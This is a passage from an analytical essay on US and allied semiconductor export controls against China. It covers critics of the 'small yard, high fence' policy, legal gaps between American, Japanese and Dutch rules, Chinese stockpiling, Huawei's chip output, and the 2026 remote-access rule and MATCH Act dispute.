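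The chip rules did not restrict sales of wind turbines or medicines, so much of what Triolo describes came from other policies. China's rare earth measures came two days after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so it is hard to attribute them to the chip controls alone. But Xi's complaint to Orlins was as broad as Triolo's, which suggests that Beijing did not separate the chip rules from the rest of American policy.

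Sullivan answered such criticism by saying that the administration did not want to expand the yard "needlessly", which left Washington to decide what expansion was needed.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons for the present controls from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. Its first lesson is that a control regime grows over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. It also finds that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and describes the present controls as similarly porous. If the first lesson holds today, Campbell was right that allies prefer narrow limits, but the limits are unlikely to stay narrow. His own comparison with the Cold War points to a further difficulty, because companies with large sales in China have more to lose than companies that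 sold little to the Soviet Union did.

#### The cost to allied companies

The administration asked allied and American companies to share the losses, and it also pointed to its consultations with allied governments. Sullivan said in October 2024 that talks with a "widening group of allies and partners" had examined the trade-offs of controls. He conceded that the governments did not necessarily agree on everything, but asked whether they were "broadly aligned on the methodology".

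Campbell gave a more general justification in the ChinaTalk interview. He said the world economy had long aimed for the lowest cost and was moving towards a system that might be "higher-cost in certain areas, maybe slightly slower", but would hold up better in a crisis. This is a good argument for having more than one supplier of an important product. It is less convincing for a Dutch or Japanese company that has lost a customer, because losing sales in China does not in itself make anyone's supplies more secure.

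#### The charge that the controls were slow and weak

Congressional Republicans mostly wanted a larger yard, a higher fence or both. In a January 2024 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) called for "denying and delaying" China's access to critical technologies while the United States invested in innovation. The committee stressed that China could not make advanced chips without technology and know-how from a small group of democracies. The administration saw its dependence on allies as a reason to keep controls narrow enough for them to accept, while the committee saw the allies' chokepoints as an opportunity to restrict China much further.

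In March 2024 McCaul said that American technology was feeding China's military expansion, including its hypersonic missile programme. *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024) reports that witnesses agreed the export control system needed "dire reform". At the July hearing, Risch called recent action against some Chinese microelectronics companies "ridiculously inadequate". He was speaking about China's support for Russia's war effort, so his criticism concerned sanctions more than the October rules. Campbell replied that the steps against financial institutions were more significant than most people understood, and that the priority was to win European support.

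Gregory Allen of CSIS criticised the timing of the controls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025), he testified that officials argue over whether to launch a surprise attack or none at all, then compromise on an "attack without the surprise". This gives China time to adjust before a control takes effect. The article gives the December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory as an example.

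Allen blamed the delay on disagreements between American departments, but Campbell's method of working through partners can cause the same kind of delay. The administration had avoided this in October 2022 by acting first, without its partners.

#### Beijing's objection

China's leaders saw the controls as part of an effort to hold their country back. Xi told visitors, including Orlins, how the Soviet Union had withdrawn its machinery from north-eastern China. Campbell said at the town hall that Xi had told the same story at the Bali summit in November 2022, a month after the first chip rule. Campbell took this to mean that China would persevere if others tried "to withhold capabilities", and he recalled that China had later detonated a nuclear weapon.

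After Campbell testified in September 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian urged the United States to "abandon Cold War zero-sum thinking". Lin was answering the claim that China was the greatest challenge in American history, and AFP does not quote him on chips.

Campbell denied that Washington wanted to keep China down. He told ChinaTalk that the international order the United States helped to build had given China some of the best decades in its history, and that he did not think Americans wanted to "somehow curtail all elements of Chinese growth". At the town hall he pointed to the Chinese goods still arriving in the United States and to investment flowing in both directions. The continuing trade is good evidence that there was no general economic blockade, but weaker evidence that Washington was not trying to hold China back in advanced technology. Campbell himself had linked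 national power in that field to market share as well as weapons. A policy that sought the largest possible lead in chips was bound to limit China's growth in that industry, even if its purpose was military.

### What he has said since leaving office

Campbell returned to the private sector after January 2025 as chairman of The Asia Group, a consultancy he had founded. Hill Heat's *Nomination of Kurt Campbell to be Deputy Secretary of State* (2023) describes it as a "strategic advisory and capital management group". This work gives him a commercial interest in the region's affairs that he did not have as an official. CSIS also lists him as a distinguished fellow at Georgetown University.

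In April 2025 Campbell and Rush Doshi, his co-author on the 2021 essay about alliances, published "Underestimating China" in *Foreign Affairs*. They called for a strategy of "allied scale", in which the United States and its partners combine their strengths to offset China's greater size. Discussing the article that month on his firm's podcast, in the episode *Dr. Kurt Campbell Returns to Tea Leaves to Discuss The China Challenge* (2025), Campbell argued that without this change the United States risked falling behind in military capabilities and technology. He wanted "capacity-centric statecraft", two-way industrial cooperation between the United States and its allies, and a protected market for the allies.

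The proposal for a protected allied market develops his earlier emphasis on running faster, but it would require much more of the allies than the chip controls did. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had to restrict exports of certain machines. Under the proposal, governments would have to favour one another's industries over China's across a far wider range of trade, a broad commitment of the kind that "small yard, high fence" had not required.

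## How far did the allied controls hold?

Japan and the Netherlands turned the understanding of January 2023 into law and kept their controls in place. But their rules were narrower than the American ones and took effect months after China knew they were coming. In late 2026, Chinese companies still could not match Nvidia's AI chips, and the US Congress was considering a bill that would push the allies to go much further.

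### Gaps between American and allied law

An export control can apply to a type of product, a named customer, a particular use, or a service such as repairing a machine. The United States uses all four against China's chip industry. In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston found that allied governments could add chips and chipmaking tools to their control lists, as Japan and the Netherlands had done, but had much weaker controls on customers, uses and services than the United States.

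| What the control covers | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can single out China and reach goods made abroad | Can list goods, but have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |
| Named customers | The Entity List includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura | EU countries have only sanctions; Japan's list covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
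| Uses | Covers the making of advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services | Americans need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |

The United States and its allies differ over services because they interpret support for weapons of mass destruction differently. In October 2022 BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips could count as such support. No ally in the CSIS comparison took that view, so Japanese and Dutch engineers could keep maintaining machines that Americans had to stop servicing. South Korea has sometimes blocked transfers of know-how to China, but under a separate law that protects industrial technology.

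A sale can get through when one ally controls a tool and another does not. The layers of a high-bandwidth memory stack exchange signals through deep vertical holes in the silicon, and both Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines that etch those holes. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, export controls cover Lam's machine but not Tokyo Electron's. A Chinese memory maker that orders from Lam must wait for an American licence, while Tokyo Electron can ship its machine without a licence and send its own engineers to maintain it. Japan could still stop the sale with a control on the customer or the use, even if the machine were missing from its list.

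Goods on the list can also be exported. American officials start from a presumption of denial, but Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not, so Japan could approve a sale that the United States would have refused.

A company may also be able to move production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Moving production of a lithography machine would be much harder, but CSIS saw good reason to expect similar diversion under the allied chip controls.

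Japan and the Netherlands wrote their 2023 rules under powers they already had, so weak laws don't fully explain why the allies took so long to act. Allen and Goldston left open whether the delay came from poor American diplomacy or from a lack of political will among the allies.

### Buying before the rules took effect

Japan and the Netherlands announced their rules in March 2023, but the Japanese rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules in September, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, most of them from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. CSIS, which took the figures from a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, called this a massive stockpiling effort.

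The totals do not separate tools the new rules would cover from ordinary ones, so some of the increase may have been for factories China was building anyway. But a machine that arrived before the deadline could keep making chips for years, especially if its manufacturer was still allowed to service it.

The same thing happened with high-bandwidth memory in 2024, after Washington signalled that it planned to restrict it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms acquired about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks in the last months of the year. Huawei's main AI processor at the time, the Ascend 910C, used eight such stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million processors before manufacturing losses. Much of the stockpile went into Huawei's 2025 production, and Epoch expects the rest to run out in 2026.

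Huawei also evaded the controls outright. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, China's leading AI chip, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The chip still depended on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, both American partners, after the first October rule had tried to cut off such supplies.

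### The December 2024 rules

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Campbell left the State Department, BIS issued two rules that addressed some of these gaps. They added 140 companies to the Entity List, restricted high-bandwidth memory and widened the foreign direct product rule.

The wider rule covered foreign chipmaking tools that contained any chip of American origin. BIS counted a chip as American if its manufacturer had used American tools to make it, and CSIS concluded that this included effectively every chip. The de minimis rule had previously exempted tools with only a small share of controlled American parts. Now a single chip was enough to bring a tool under American jurisdiction, so toolmakers could no longer realistically avoid the controls by removing American parts.

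BIS exempted tools from Japan and the Netherlands because both countries had their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea, so Korean tools and memory needed an American licence. South Korea might be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls. An allied government could therefore keep authority over its own exporters by restricting them itself.

That month Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had to make sure China could not simply buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. The exemption served this aim only to the extent that Japanese and Dutch law restricted those goods. Tokyo Electron's etching machine, for example, remained outside the controls because the exemption left its regulation to Japan.

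### What Huawei and SMIC can make

By late 2026 Huawei was making far more AI processors than before, but they were much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI compares the two companies by converting their output into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor that began shipping in 2022.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
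| Transistors per square millimetre, best process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's output had nearly doubled from about 800,000 processors in 2025, but its total computing power was still less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. SMIC, which makes most of the 950's dies, uses manufacturing processes equivalent to the 5- to 7-nanometre generations, and Epoch expects it to remain at that level until at least the end of the decade.

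The 1.5 million processors fall into three groups according to the memory they use. About 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can supply. Another 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the remaining 510,000, about a third of the total, depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it was shipping.

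In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next processor by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

Epoch considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of those in the firm's baseline forecast. But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say that SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity constrains China's efforts to replace Nvidia more immediately than chip design does. Huawei may have enough wafers while its smaller rivals do not.

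The American restriction on Korean high-bandwidth memory matters most if the memory shortage is worse than the wafer shortage. Otherwise, the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools matter more.

Estimates of China's AI chip supply are rough. For 2025, the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei alone would ship 805,000, according to The Decoder. Part of the difference may come from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, which let it ship chips that China could not have made by itself.

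### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the controls are working. In December 2025, he compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by then, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. McGuire attributes the gap to American and allied controls on chipmaking tools, which have kept SMIC from moving to a more advanced process.

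*Hard Then, Harder Now* says Huawei came back "arguably stronger" from early American restrictions that were supposed to cripple it, after developing its own technology and an operating system. Its sales support this view. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The controls removed Nvidia's best products from the market and so gave Huawei customers it might not otherwise have won.

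Both accounts can be right, because one compares Huawei with Nvidia and the other compares it with its own past. Revenue is poor evidence of technical progress when buyers have few alternatives. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors but could not complete the training, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But customers who must use Ascend help Huawei find and fix the processors' faults, which could make its later products more competitive.

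The effort to replace American suppliers began before the October 2022 rule. By May 2021, YMTC had had more than 800 people working on it full-time for two years, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by CSIS. The allied controls of 2023 therefore cannot have started this work, though the earlier restrictions on Huawei may have encouraged it.

The evidence that export controls slowed Chinese chipmakers is strongest for the most advanced chips. SMIC cannot print denser circuits economically without extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch have withheld since 2019, before Campbell joined the White House. The 2023 rules mainly affected how many older immersion machines and other tools China could add. Their effect is harder to measure because Chinese chipmakers bought so many tools before the deadline.

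The early gaps in the American chip rules may have mattered as much for AI models as any gap in allied law. DeepSeek trained R1, the model that surprised investors on its release in January 2025, on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia was allowed to sell those chips to China until October 2023. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts.

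### The Cold War precedent

The Cold War committee CoCom had advantages that today's arrangement lacks. From 1949, most NATO members, and later Japan, met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of banned technology, and they mostly agreed on the threat. Today's allies have no such committee for chips, and each writes its own lists.

Even so, companies broke CoCom's rules. In 1987 American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the machinery to make them.

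CoCom may still have slowed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Epoch estimates a similar gap between Huawei and Nvidia, of three to four years. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mostly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese firms can. It also warns that Washington damaged its alliances during the Cold War when it grew frustrated with allied enforcement and applied its own controls to allied companies.

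### New pressure on the allies

The second Trump administration tried to close the gap in services early in 2025 by negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories. But it then loosened American controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip previously allowed. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with a rule that allowed case-by-case review of licence applications. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

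This weakened the argument that American companies were giving up sales too, which had helped persuade the allies in 2023. But shipments had halted by late November 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

#### Remote access to chips

American controls had restricted chip shipments but generally let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits such rentals. BIS (2026) issued the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

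Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined computing score of 12 million, on the scale that rates the A100 at 4,992, so about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s would reach it. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across linked data centres.

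The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington could impose these requirements without new allied laws because the foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. China's commerce ministry objected that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

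#### The MATCH Act

The American exemption leaves controls on Japanese and Dutch chipmaking machines largely to those countries' own governments. In April 2026, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to bring allied controls into line with American ones. The bill would cover immersion lithography machines and support for equipment already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk.

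In July the South China Morning Post reported that the Senate was set to add the bill to its annual defence legislation, along with two others on chip exports. Chow (2026) noted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Congress was trying to tighten restrictions while the administration was relaxing some of them.

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill in June, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch. Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state report drawing on Politico, quoted the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed,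 not imposed".

Sefcovic also said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage. That may be true of goods on the control lists, but the American complaint is about sales and services that European law still permits. The bill would close more of those gaps than the 2023 understanding did, but it would give up the consent that understanding depended on.

On 2 December, with Congress still undecided, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" during a visit to Paris. He planned to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami, according to another Global Times article, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), which cited Reuters. Standing beside Jetten, President Emmanuel Macron of France said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure.
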